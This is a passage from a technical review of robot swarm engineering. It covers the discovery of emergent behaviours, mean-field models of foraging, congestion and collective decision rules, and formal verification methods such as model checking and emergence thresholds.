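In a sixth group, which the team called random, each robot circled on its own. Nobody had previously shown that robots with a single one-bit sensor could disperse, mill or follow walls. Researchers had found cyclic pursuit in an earlier search for a gathering controller, but considered it a dead end.

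The catalogue depended on how the team sorted the runs. A second clustering method, applied to the same archive, found many variations of cyclic pursuit but missed milling. Brown and colleagues accept that the boundaries between behaviours are subjective. The observer's role in defining emergence therefore has a practical consequence, since two engineers with the same data could give a customer different lists of behaviours.

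### Learning how to describe a behaviour

Choosing five good measurements takes expertise, and other robots may need different ones. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (Mattson and Brown, 2023) replaces the measurements with a neural network that describes a small picture of the robots' trails. A person sorts some of the pictures into kinds, adding new kinds as needed, and the network learns to give pictures of the same kind similar descriptions. Novelty search then uses these descriptions.

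For robots with one sensor, this produced the same catalogue as before. For robots with two, it found an average of 6.1 kinds of behaviour, compared with 5.1 using the hand-made measurements. Both figures include random circling. The study as a whole also found two new behaviours: a ring of robots circling around a smaller ring, and a closed path with dents in it.

To save computing time, Mattson and Brown discarded controllers that seemed unlikely to produce anything interesting, such as those that kept robots near their starting positions. This cut the share of uninteresting behaviours in a random sample from 77.7 to 40.1 per cent. This filter makes sense for discovering new patterns but less so for finding hazards, because an operator may need to know that a swarm can stay put and block a doorway.

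*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, the 2025 study that refined a simulator with measurements from real robots, also removed the human labels. Its network learned to give similar descriptions to cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the same video. This method found dispersal, which the five hand-made measurements never did in the same tests because they often failed to distinguish it from random circling. But a network trained on mirror images probably learns to treat clockwise and anticlockwise circling as the same, a difference that Brown's team had recorded.

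### Testing the catalogue on real robots

The earlier catalogues existed only in simulation. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* tested its discoveries on eight small 3D-printed robots, each with a one-bit sensor. Six searches, three with each kind of description, returned 60 controllers. Half of these produced a recognisable group behaviour, always aggregation, cyclic pursuit or dispersal. On the real robots, 20 of these 30 worked at the first attempt and 27 within three, without any adjustment.

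The team then repeated the learned search in the original simulator, which lacked friction in collisions and let robots drive too fast for their sensors. The search returned 18 controllers with a recognisable behaviour, but only four worked on the real robots at the first attempt and five within three attempts. This simulator also produced milling and wall following, neither of which worked on the real robots. The robots couldn't slide along the walls, and milling led to head-on collisions in which they got stuck.

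An inaccurate simulator can therefore lead a catalogue to include behaviours that the real robots cannot produce. Trials can remove these, but these trials could not reveal behaviours missing from the catalogue. If friction makes a behaviour possible on the robots but not in the simulator, the search would not find it, and nobody would select it for a trial.

### When robots form a circle

A catalogue lists the possible behaviours, but an engineer also needs to know which conditions produce each one. In *Indirect Swarm Control*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023) kept one controller fixed and varied the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of their view. Each robot follows the one-sensor rule from Vega and Nowzari's six-dot example, in which it drives at a constant speed v and turns left or right at a rate ω, depending on whether it sees another robot.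 The study calls the circle that the robots can form "milling", although it is the neat kind that Brown's team called "cyclic pursuit".

If N robots stand evenly spaced on a circle of radius R, each is 2R·sin(180°/N) from the next. Setting this distance equal to the sensor's range γ gives

R = γ / (2 sin(180°/N))

Vega and colleagues proved that a perfect circle of this radius will persist if the sensor's angle of view is exactly 360°/N and v/ω is no greater than R. Twelve robots with a range of 1 metre would need a 30-degree view and would circle at a radius of 1.93 metres.

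The proof covers an existing, undisturbed circle. It does not show that scattered robots will form one. In simulations that met the conditions, the robots usually formed a circle, but some swarms close to the limit on v/ω eventually fell into disorder. Other settings produced ellipses, separate groups, or circles that pulsed or repeatedly collapsed and formed again.

For settings the proof does not cover, the team drew phase diagrams, which show the outcome for each combination of settings. For robots with a 12-degree view, the diagram predicted that neat circles would need at least nine robots, and trials with 4 to 11 robots confirmed this. The diagram also predicts that the circle will break up at 31 robots, but the team had only 11.

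Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, ran ten simulations for each combination of settings and coloured the map by how often the behaviour appeared. If a robot fails to start, an operator could use such a map to check whether the others can still do the job. In a trial with wheeled robots that had a 50-degree view, six formed a stable circle, as predicted. The map also predicted success with seven, but their circle gradually broke apart, even though seven is closer than six to 7.2, the theoretical ideal for a 50-degree view under the 2023 condition.

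Diffusion, in which robots spread out evenly, was much more reliable. A robot reverses if it sees another and otherwise turns on the spot. In simulation, the result did not depend on speed or turning rate, and real robots spread out in every trial.

The size of the successful region on a map also depends on the definition of success. Both studies measured how far a group was from a perfect circle by

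(farthest distance from centre − nearest distance) / nearest distance

The 2023 study accepted values below 0.3, while the 2026 study accepted only those below 0.01. Robots between 1 and 1.2 metres from the centre score 0.2, so they count as a circle only under the 2023 threshold.

### When a search finds nothing

The rarest behaviour in the two-sensor catalogue was the path with dents. Mattson and Brown found it once in 160 randomly chosen controllers, but their own method, which performed best overall, did not find it. They think other behaviours probably remain undiscovered.

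If a behaviour occurs in one controller out of 160, a random sample of 160 controllers has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 480 controllers, or about three million if the behaviour occurs in one controller out of a million. Novelty search should do better than random sampling, but it may not. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) found 23 behaviours in swarms that mixed different types of robot. Its fully automatic search did worse than random sampling, while a search guided by a person did better than both.

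A search would have to cover starting positions as well as controllers. Daymude's team found that the controller that won the grid search can deadlock, but only from special starting positions. The pulsing and collapsing circles also need particular starts, which is why they were missing from the 2023 phase diagrams. Even ten successful simulations out of ten at a point on the map don't rule out a failure rate of one in four, because a behaviour that fails that often would still succeed ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

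The catalogues of behaviours came from swarms of 30, 24 and 8 robots. Brown and colleagues left open how the list would change with the number of robots or the shape of the arena.

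## Equations that describe the swarm as a whole

Simulating a swarm takes longer the more robots it has. A mean-field model avoids this by tracking only the share of the swarm in each state, so solving it is as quick for ten thousand robots as for ten. It can also show why a behaviour appears, which simulated runs usually do not.

### From a controller to an equation

Take a foraging controller with two states. A robot searches until it finds an item, carries it to the nest and starts searching again, and someone replaces each item it takes. Let s be the share of robots that are searching, so that 1 − s is the share carrying. If searching robots find items at a rate a, and carrying robots reach the nest at a rate b, then

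ds/dt = −as + b(1 − s)

The rates can be estimated from simple geometry. A robot that drives at 0.15 metres a second and detects items up to half a metre to either side sweeps 0.15 square metres of floor each second. With 20 items scattered over 100 square metres, it finds 0.15 × 20/100 = 0.03 items a second, or about one every 33 seconds. If the trip home takes 50 seconds on average, b is 1/50 = 0.02 per second.

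The share stops changing when as = b(1 − s), which gives

s = b/(a + b) = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4

In a swarm of 50, about 20 robots will be searching and 30 carrying, and the swarm will deliver 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 items a second. If all the robots start by searching, the fraction searching, s, falls to 0.43 within a minute, although none of these figures appears in the controller.

Real models have more states. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) models robots that store items in a cloakroom. The model counts how many robots are searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding each other. In the lecture *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (2015), Winfield described a model of foraging robots whose rates came from geometry. He compared it with simulation and then used it to find better controller settings. Engineers can also measure the rates on one or two robots, or adjust them until the model matches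 a whole swarm. A match reached by adjustment is weaker evidence, because the rates were fitted to the data the model is supposed to predict.

### What the averages leave out

The foraging equation assumes that the swarm is well mixed, meaning that every robot is equally likely to be anywhere. But robots leaving the nest all start from the same place and soon clear the items nearby, so they find fewer than 0.03 items a second. The equation also leaves out crowding, so it predicts that doubling the number of robots doubles the deliveries, even when the robots can barely move.

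The equation is also less accurate for small swarms, because it leaves out random variation. The number of robots searching at a given moment has a standard deviation of √(N·s·(1 − s)), which is 3.5 around an average of 20 in a swarm of 50, and 1.1 around an average of two in a swarm of five. In the swarm of five, no robots are searching about 8 per cent of the time, but the equation gives a constant value of two.

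A master equation accounts for chance by giving the probability of every possible count instead of just the average. It is often too hard to solve, so researchers use the Gillespie algorithm, which simulates the random switches one at a time without tracking where the robots are. Other models include some of the spatial structure. Correll and Martinoli's *Modeling Self-Organized Aggregation in a Swarm of Miniature Robots* counts the robots in clusters of each size, because a robot's chance of joining or leaving a cluster depends on the cluster's size. Models with full spatial detail use equations for the density of robots at each point.

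Coppola and colleagues object that such an analysis depends on statistical assumptions that do not always hold. When they fail, the loss of accuracy varies. A foraging model in *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) was accurate for large simulated swarms whose performance was roughly the sum of the individual robots' performance. In many cases, it was also accurate for swarms that were small or did not meet this condition.

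### Predicting a radio-linked swarm

In *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots* (2008), Winfield and colleagues modelled the alpha swarm, whose robots turn back when they have fewer than α neighbours in radio range. To predict how well connected the swarm would be, they split each of the controller's behaviours into separate states by number of neighbours, so driving forward with seven neighbours is a different state from driving forward with eight.

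Let Nᵢ be the average number of robots driving forward with i neighbours. Let gᵢ and lᵢ be the probabilities that such a robot gains or loses a neighbour before its next radio check. For i above α, the equation is

Nᵢ(next) = Nᵢ + gᵢ₋₁Nᵢ₋₁ + lᵢ₊₁Nᵢ₊₁ − (gᵢ + lᵢ)Nᵢ

The two added terms represent robots arriving from the neighbouring states, and the subtracted term represents robots leaving. For α and below, the equations also include robots that turn back.

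The team calculated the probabilities from geometry. The robots had a radio range of 2 metres, drove at 0.15 metres a second and checked their neighbours every 3 seconds. Two robots driving directly apart separate by 0.9 metres between checks, so only neighbours in the outermost 0.9 metres of the range can move out of range before the next check. If the robots are evenly spread, about 74 per cent of a robot's neighbours are in that ring. The team also assumed how often neighbours are approaching. For a robot that has turned back, they assumed this figure falls linearly from 100 per cent towards 50 per cent as its number of neighbours rises from zero towards α. They did not fit any of these values to simulation data.

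They compared the model with 40 simulated robots, using α values of 5, 10 and 15 and ten runs of 10,000 seconds for each. In both the model and the simulation, the distribution of neighbour counts was bell-shaped and peaked just below α, and the two peaks always matched or nearly matched. The model also helps explain why the swarm stays together. A robot with fewer than about α − 1 neighbours is more likely to gain one than to lose one, and a robot with more is more likely to lose one. The swarm would disperse if robots were always more likely to lose neighbours, and clump together if they were always more likely to gain them.

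The details were less accurate. When α was 5, the model somewhat underestimated the number of robots in each type of behaviour but overestimated the number with very many neighbours. When α was 10, it overestimated the number of robots driving forward with fewer than α neighbours, and this error was larger when α was 15. At both higher values, it also missed the robots with few or no neighbours that appeared in the simulation. This omission is serious because a robot with no neighbours is lost, and an operator would want to know how often that happens. Winfield and colleagues mainly blame the assumption that robots are evenly spread, which is least accurate at the edge of the swarm.

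To locate the other errors, they replaced the geometric probabilities with ones measured in the simulation. The model still predicted too few robots turning back, almost certainly because it lets a robot lose only one neighbour at a time. This error was smaller with the geometric probabilities, apparently because two errors partly cancelled out.

The team calls the agreement reasonable but gives no overall error and did not compare the model with real robots. The model also cannot show whether the swarm has split, because it only counts neighbours.

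### More robots, then too many

The foraging equation predicts that performance keeps rising as the swarm grows. In most studies it rises, reaches a peak and then falls as robots get in each other's way. Hamann (2013), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, describes this with a formula that multiplies the benefit of cooperation by the cost of interference. With its constants combined, it is

performance = A · N^b · e^(−cN)

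The factor N^b grows with the number of robots N, while e^(−cN) shrinks, and their product peaks at N = b/c. If b is 2 and c is 0.1, the best size is 20 robots, and a swarm of 40 performs 54 per cent as well.

Hamann fitted the formula to results for foraging, collective decisions, the formation of tree-like structures and swarm taxis, in which a swarm moves towards a beacon that no single robot can locate. These fits are weak evidence on their own, because a curve with adjustable height, position and width will fit many single-peaked results. Hamann therefore also used the formula to predict swarm taxis performance at other swarm sizes, after estimating the interference part from simulations without cooperation and the rest from swarms of 20 to 22 robots. This prediction required data from close to the best size.

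The taxis simulations also showed that the average speed can be misleading. With fewer than about 15 robots, the swarms' speeds clustered around one value, but with more they split into two groups. Some swarms moved steadily towards the beacon, while others stayed almost in place because their robots kept turning to avoid each other. The average fell between the two groups, at a speed that few or no swarms actually had. The simulation had no noise, so the robots' starting positions alone determined which group a swarm fell into.

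In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) found the same split in two more simulated systems. In one, robots nudge scattered objects towards a goal. In the other, thousands of robots carry goods along rails in a planned warehouse. The warehouse robots follow planned routes and may have some central coordination, so they are only partly a swarm.

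| Task | Runs per setting | Best performance | Some runs fail from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm taxis | 800 | about 15 robots | about 15 robots |
| Moving objects to a goal | 1,000 | about 6 robots | about 10 robots |
| Warehouse | 96 | just before congestion | about 10,000 arrivals an hour |

In swarm taxis and the warehouse, failures begin almost exactly where performance is best, so tuning the system for maximum output risks collapse. The object-moving task has a safety margin, because a swarm of six robots is well below the size at which failures begin.

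To explain the split, Kuckling and colleagues use a mean-field model with three states. A robot can work alone, share space with others or be obstructed. With s, g and f as the numbers of robots in these states, and N as the total,

ds/dt = −2k₁s² − k₂sg − k₃sf + k₄g

df/dt = 2k₅g² + k₆gf − k₇f

g = N − s − f

The products represent meetings between robots. For example, lone robots meet each other at a rate proportional to s², and the factor of 2 appears because each meeting moves two robots out of that state. The term k₆gf makes congestion self-reinforcing, because obstructed robots obstruct others.

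For some values of the constants, swarms within a range of sizes have two stable outcomes, one with mostly free robots and one with mostly obstructed ones. If an operator keeps adding robots to a swarm that is working well, a single extra robot can eventually cause a jam. Removing that robot doesn't clear the jam, and the operator has to keep removing robots until the jammed outcome is no longer stable.

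When the swarm is near the critical size, the model also takes an extremely long time to settle. A swarm can therefore perform well throughout a test and then jam, or finish its mission before the jam develops. Kuckling and colleagues describe such a swarm as living on "borrowed time". It would be hard to distinguish from a stable swarm in a short trial, so engineers need long trials, including some with more robots than they plan to use. They should look at the spread of results as well as the average.

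The constants in the model are illustrative and were not measured on robots. The evidence for the two outcomes comes from simulations, and Kuckling and colleagues say more evidence is needed to establish whether the effect matters in industry.

### Choosing between two options

Group equations have been especially useful for collective decisions, such as which of several sites a swarm should visit. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules. In direct switching, a robot copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. In cross-inhibition, which honeybees use to choose a nest site, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes uncommitted, and only uncommitted robots adopt a new opinion. Under both rules, robots advertise better options for longer.

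Some opinions do not come from ordinary neighbours. A robot may look for itself, hear from a stubborn robot that never changes its mind, or receive a message that an attacker has altered. Zakir and colleagues call these influences asocial and show that all three have the same effect in a mean-field model. Let η be the share of updates that are asocial, and let ηₐ and η_b be the fractions of those that favour options A and B. If a and b are the shares of robots supporting each option, and qₐ and q_b are the options' qualities, direct switching follows

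da/dt = ab(1 − η)(qₐ − q_b) + η(bηₐ − aη_b), with b = 1 − a

Cross-inhibition also has a share u of uncommitted robots:

da/dt = a(1 − η)(qₐu − q_b b) + η(uηₐ − aη_b)

db/dt = b(1 − η)(q_b u − qₐa) + η(uη_b − bηₐ), with u = 1 − a − b

The difference between the rules is easiest to see when both options have a quality of 1 and asocial updates favour neither. Let L = a − b be the lead of option A. Subtracting the equations gives

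direct switching: dL/dt = −ηL

cross-inhibition: dL/dt = L[(1 − η)u − η/2]

Under direct switching, any lead shrinks whenever η is above zero, so the swarm ends up evenly split. Under cross-inhibition, a lead grows as long as there are enough uncommitted robots to recruit. At an even split, a, b and u are all one third, so the bracket is positive if η is below 0.4, and a small chance lead then grows into a clear majority.

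Direct switching works better when the options differ in quality, but often only slightly better. With qualities of 1 and 0.92 and no asocial updates, the equation predicts that the whole swarm eventually chooses A. The predicted share falls to 77 per cent if 5 per cent of updates are asocial and unbiased, and to 58 per cent if 20 per cent are.

Cross-inhibition can also deadlock if asocial influence is strong enough. Zakir and colleagues put the limit at an η of about 0.4, or about 0.17 if robots adopt asocial information immediately instead of first becoming uncommitted. An earlier study with 100 robots, *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022), predicts deadlock when stubborn robots exceed 40 per cent of the population.

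Cross-inhibition can also lead the swarm to agree on the worse option. For many settings, a majority for either option is stable, and the starting opinions and chance determine which one wins. Simulations with the Gillespie algorithm showed that larger swarms make this mistake less often, because random fluctuations affect them less. Moderate asocial influence can even help by making the wrong majority unstable. Direct switching may be preferable when the final decision belongs to a human operator, who can infer from a narrow majority that the options are close.

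The team tested the predictions with 100 simulated Kilobots and then 50 real ones, which had to choose between red and blue on a floor one metre square. The basic equations predicted the general pattern in simulation. A more detailed version, with separate states for examining an option and advertising it, also came close to the simulated numbers.

The 24 real trials covered both rules, two differences in quality and two levels of bias, with three trials for each combination. Five per cent of updates were asocial, and either half or 70 per cent of these favoured the worse option. Half the robots started with each opinion. A trial ended when 70 per cent of the robots had agreed for a minute, or after 20 minutes. The results followed the predicted trends. They deviated slightly near full agreement, probably because some robots got stuck at the edges.

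Three trials per combination are too few to measure how often a swarm chooses wrongly. The floor also transmitted its colour and wall warnings to the robots, so the trials tested the decision rule under easier conditions than robots would face elsewhere. Zakir and colleagues found that cross-inhibition takes about the same time with 50 robots as with 250, but their calculation leaves out physical interference, which makes performance collapse in Hamann's simulations.

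### Adding space to the equations

A model published in June 2026, in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, describes where robots are as well as what they are doing. For each state σ, such as searching or carrying, ρ is the density of robots at each point, and it changes according to

∂ρ_σ/∂t = −∇·(u_σρ_σ) + ∇·(D_σ∇ρ_σ) + R_σ(ρ)

The first term moves robots in a preferred direction u, for example towards the nest. The second spreads them from crowded areas to emptier ones at a rate set by D. The third switches robots between states without changing their total number. A neural network on each robot uses local observations to set the strength of these three effects, and the robot converts them into a velocity:

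v = u − (D/ρ)∇ρ

Training rewards the network for completing the task and penalises it when the swarm departs from the equation. The robots therefore learn to follow the equation, which reverses the usual order of modelling.

The system, called PhySwarm, performed three tasks in simulation and on e-pucks: foraging, passing through a narrow corridor in formation, and searching for a target while keeping a communication link to base. In simulation it collected more items than a hand-designed state machine. When some robots failed, foraging slowed but continued, and the formation was disturbed but recovered.

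To check the swarm against the equation, the researchers compared the actual density of robots with a reference density calculated from the network's settings at the same moment. They describe the difference as "bounded", with temporary increases when robots changed state or failed, but give no typical size in the main text. This is a weak result, because the difference between two smoothed densities in a finite arena is always bounded. The reference also relies on current settings, so the comparison measures consistency with the model rather than forecast error.

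The researchers acknowledge that density estimates become less reliable in very small, sparse or fragmented swarms. This could be a problem in trials with real robots, which usually involve too few robots to approximate a continuous density. The researchers have not yet run tests with mixed types of robot, larger spaces, three-dimensional movement or long outdoor missions.

### Which questions the equations can answer

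Group equations can often show whether a behaviour will appear, provided it can be expressed as numbers of robots in different states. They can also show why it appears, as with the growing lead in cross-inhibition. They also help estimate average performance and speed, but near a critical size these averages should be used alongside repeated simulations or a model that includes chance.

When conditions vary, equations are most useful for predicting the effect of swarm size, which an engineer can change without running a new simulation. The effect of surroundings is harder to predict, because a wall or a patch of poor radio reception changes the prediction only if someone works out how it affects the rates or uses a model that includes space.

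The equations can reveal unwanted outcomes, such as a jam or agreement on the worse option, but only among the states they include. If they have no state for a robot stuck against a wall, they will predict zero stuck robots, however often robots get stuck.

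## Checking every possible behaviour with formal verification

Formal verification aims to establish that a swarm will never do something. Neither group equations nor simulations can establish this, because the equations predict averages and each simulation shows only one run. Formal verification instead checks a mathematical model of the swarm against a precise statement of what the swarm should do. The most common method is model checking, in which a program examines every run that the model allows.

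### States, transitions and properties

A state is a complete description of the model at one moment, including details such as each robot's position, heading and current behaviour. A transition is a step that the rules permit from one state to another. Some states have several transitions leading out of them, for instance when a robot may turn left or right at random, so the model has many possible runs.

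Engineers write the property in temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "always from now on", and F means "at some point from now on". If c stands for "robot 1 has a neighbour in radio range", then

- G c means that robot 1 never loses contact
- F c means that it has contact at least once
- G F c means that, at every moment, another contact still lies ahead, so the robot is reconnected again and again.

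G F c, which requires c to hold infinitely often, is a suitable property to check for the alpha rule, under which a robot turns back when it has too few neighbours in radio range. The robot reacts only after losing contact, so even a swarm that works as intended violates G c, which requires c to hold at all times.

A model checker can check endless runs because the model has a finite number of states, so any endless run must eventually return to a state it has already visited. If G F c is false, some path leads from a starting state into a loop in which robot 1 never has contact. The model checker searches for such a loop. If it finds one, it prints the path as a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds in every run.

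Each simulation run samples only one possible behaviour. Suppose a swarm breaks up only if 20 random left-or-right turns all go a particular way, a chance of about one in a million. A thousand simulations would almost certainly miss this failure. A model checker would find it, although ordinary model checking would not show how rare it is.

### The alpha rule on a small grid

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked whether the alpha rule reconnects every robot again and again. They placed two or three robots on a square grid, from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 squares in size. A robot that left the grid on one side re-entered on the opposite side. Each robot faced north, south, east or west, moved one square at a time, and had a radio range of one square in every direction, including diagonally. They set α to 1, so a robot with a single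 neighbour counted as connected.

The team also had to decide how the robots' movements fit together in time. They tried four assumptions:

| Timing | What it allows | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | One robot may take many steps while another waits, but none waits for ever | Fails | Fails |
| Flexible turns | Each robot moves once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
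| Fixed turns | Each robot moves once per round, always in the same order | Fails | Fails |
| Synchrony | All robots move at the same moment | Holds | Fails |

Dixon and colleagues expected asynchrony to be the most realistic assumption, because real robots have no shared clock and their motors differ slightly. But the counterexamples relied on one robot driving a long way while the other stood still. Even when the robots took fixed turns, one that lost contact had to wait for the other to move before it could react. Real robots check for neighbours several times during each movement step, so two robots that lose contact turn back at almost the same time. The team therefore chose synchrony. Choosing an assumption after seeing which one gives a good result would normally be suspect, but the way real robots work gave the team an independent reason for the choice.

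The failure with three robots is more informative. In one counterexample, robots A and B start next to each other and drive north, while C starts beside them and drives south. After one step C is out of range, so it turns round and follows the others, two squares behind. C never catches up, because all three move at the same speed and A and B don't turn back while they still have each other as neighbours.

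Doubling the radio range did not solve the problem, and neither did raising α to 2. The counterexamples confirm the known flaw in the alpha rule that Nembrini designed the beta rule to fix. Dixon's team ran a separate simulation from the counterexamples' starting positions and saw the same kind of failure each time.

The counterexample shows a real weakness in the rule, but it does not show that a real robot would be lost for good. In the model, A and B drive along exactly parallel lines forever. Real robots' headings would drift, so A and B would probably separate eventually and turn back, perhaps towards C.

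Dixon and colleagues proved that, when the robots act in step, a counterexample that does not depend on the grid's joined edges also works on every larger grid. The failures therefore also occur in larger arenas. The researchers gave no such proof for the successes with two robots, which were verified only on the grids they tested.

### State explosion

The team stopped at three robots because the number of states grows so quickly with each added robot, which is known as the state explosion problem. On an 8 by 8 grid, a robot has 64 possible positions, 4 headings and 2 modes of movement (driving forward or trying to regain contact), which gives 64 × 4 × 2 = 512 states. Two robots have 512² = 262,144 joint states, and three have 512³, or about 134 million. Four would have about 69 billion, and ten would have about 10²⁷. Most of the two-robot checks took less than two minutes, while some of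 the three-robot checks took several hours.

Faster computers help little, because each extra robot multiplies the number of states by 512. A computer that could handle a thousand times as many states would allow only one more robot. Treating identical robots as interchangeable reduces the number of states, but not by enough. Ten robots can swap places in about 3.6 million ways, and dividing 10²⁷ states by that number still leaves more than 10²⁰.

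### Counting robots instead of tracking them

One way to avoid the problem is to count the robots in each state instead of tracking each robot. Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2010), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, did this for a foraging swarm in which each robot is searching, grabbing food, depositing it, returning empty-handed or resting. For 100 robots, counting reduces the number of possible combinations of these five states from about 10⁷⁰ to about 4.6 million. Timers for how long robots stay in each state add to this number.

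The team used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability that a property holds. In their model, food adds energy to the swarm and searching uses it up. Across swarms of 100 to 500 robots and the full range of probabilities of finding food, they found a probability of 0.59 that the swarm would stay at or above its initial energy from 2,000 seconds until the run ended at 10,000 seconds.

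The 0.59 is probably the share of settings that keep the swarm supplied with energy, not the chance that a particular swarm will succeed. At each step the model moves the expected number of robots between states, rounded to whole robots, so a given combination of settings seems always to lead to the same outcome. The team also checked a case in which food became steadily scarcer, and the swarm's energy never fell below 95 per cent of its initial value in any run, for any swarm size from 100 to 500 robots.

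Like the simpler group equations, the counts don't include the robots' positions, so this model cannot express a property such as "every robot has a neighbour in range". It also leaves out collision avoidance.

### One answer for every larger swarm

Verifying a property for exactly 50 robots does not show that it still holds for the 49 that remain when one breaks down. Parameterised verification tries to determine whether a property holds for swarms of every size. This problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every model. Researchers therefore restrict the models or change the question.

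Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, looked for a cutoff, a swarm size at which the verification result is the same as for every larger swarm. For the alpha rule on a 5 by 5 grid, their program found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes. Three robots are not guaranteed to keep reconnecting, so no larger swarm is either. Checking larger swarms directly took 197 seconds for five robots and exceeded the time limit for seven.

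In one failing run, two robots set off east, while the third goes west, turns round and follows them for ever. The failure persists in larger swarms because any additional robots can go east with the first two. The model has no collision avoidance, which makes it easy for extra robots to join a group without disturbing it. A property "fails" if at least one possible run violates it, so the result does not imply that large swarms usually break up.

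The search for a cutoff may go on for ever, because some swarms don't have one. In a second paper from 2015, *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore asked a different question, which is whether a property holds in all swarms above some size. They call that size an emergence threshold. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Follow a few robots in full, as many as the property mentions. Summarise the others by listing which individual states contain at least one of them. The list does not record how many robots are in each state, so it is no longer for 20,000 robots than for 20.
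2. Unfold this model into a tree of possible runs, and cut off a branch once it has repeated a loop more often than the property can detect.
3. Count how many robots are needed to produce each remaining branch. The largest count gives the threshold.

Above the threshold, extra robots cannot produce new behaviour that changes whether the property holds. One ordinary model check at the threshold therefore shows whether it holds for every larger swarm.

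Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that the procedure is sound (its answers are correct) and complete (it always reaches an answer) for swarms of identical robots that move at the same time on a finite grid. Both results cover only sufficiently large swarms, which is how the procedure avoids the general undecidability result. Swarms below the threshold may behave differently.

They applied the procedure to a simplified beta rule on a 5 by 5 grid with a radio range of one square, checking whether every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot. The property failed at the threshold of 16 robots, so no swarm of that size or larger is certain to form a permanent cluster. This property is much stricter than reconnecting again and again, so its failure does not mean that the beta rule has the same flaw as the alpha rule.

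It is also not entirely clear which rule they tested. The paper sets β to 0 and says that a robot turns back when fewer than β neighbours are still in contact with a lost robot. No count can be less than zero, so a robot following this wording would never turn back. The original rule uses "β or fewer", and the paper's model may do the same.

The grid has 25 squares however many robots there are, so "every larger swarm" means more robots on the same squares, many of them sharing one. The result does not cover swarms that need more floor as they grow, as real swarms usually do. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) instead studies robots on a ring with any number of positions. It proves that safety properties are decidable if the robots move synchronously, but undecidable in general if they do not. Timing assumptions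 can therefore determine whether an automatic method can exist, as well as what answer it gives.

### Adding probability to the threshold

*Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) extended the method to robots that choose actions at random. The extended method checks properties that have a deadline, such as "with probability at least 0.9, this robot has contact within 10 steps".

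The method relies on the fact that, in a large enough swarm, at least one robot will almost certainly take each available action. If each of M robots independently goes left or right with equal probability, the chance that they cover both directions is 1 − 2 × (½)^M, which exceeds 99 per cent once there are eight robots. Lomuscio and Pirovano first calculate how likely the property is to hold if every possible action occurs, then work out how many robots are needed to make that assumption likely enough.

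They tested the method on robots that cover a grid by moving to the neighbouring square with the fewest recorded visits. All the robots start in one corner, and opposite edges of the grid join up. The table shows how many robots are enough to visit every square by the deadline, for three required probabilities:

| Grid | Moves allowed | 25% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 2 | 16 | 20 | 51 |
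| 5 by 5 | 4 | 70 | 85 | 183 |

These deadlines are the shortest possible, since a robot needs four moves to reach the farthest square of the 5 by 5 grid. The swarm can meet them because it has enough robots for at least one to take each useful route. For a 10 by 10 grid, the program established in about four seconds that a large enough swarm would have at least a 25 per cent chance of success, but it ran out of time before finding how many robots that would take.

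The thresholds are sufficient, but fewer robots might also work. An engineer would be unlikely to use 183 robots to inspect 25 squares. The results are useful as proof that adding robots eventually works in this model, but they are a poor guide to how many to use.

### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

Statistical model checking simulates a finite number of runs, instead of examining every possible one, and uses a statistical test to decide whether they are sufficient evidence that the system meets its specification (Legay and Delahaye, 2010, *Statistical Model Checking*). Suppose a swarm must succeed at least 95 per cent of the time, and it succeeds in 490 of 500 runs. If its true success rate were only 95 per cent, at least 490 successes would occur less than once in a thousand such tests. The engineer can therefore accept the swarm with a known risk of error.

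If p is the observed success rate in n runs, the 99 per cent confidence interval is roughly

p ± 2.58 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 runs, the margin is about 6 percentage points for a success rate of 50 per cent and 2 points for a rate of 97 per cent. The formula does not include the number of robots or states, so a larger swarm does not require more runs for a given margin, although each run takes longer.

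Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, compared statistical checking with exhaustive checking. They modelled small aircraft that search for a person on the ground and form a chain of radio links back to base. The aircraft choose their routes using virtual pheromone, based on the scent trails of army ants. On a computer with 196 gigabytes of memory, exhaustive checking worked for five, six and seven aircraft, but the model for eight had too many states. They used statistical checking for up to 20 aircraft, with 500 runs for each property.

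With five aircraft, the chance of reaching the person within 30 minutes ranged from 4 to 98 per cent, depending on the person's location. The average over all locations was close to the results of earlier simulations, with somewhat larger differences at a few swarm sizes. The model assumed that aircraft never collide, although 2.6 per cent of the 7,500 aircraft in those simulations did. Exhaustive and statistical checks both leave out collisions, so neither can assess the risk of them.

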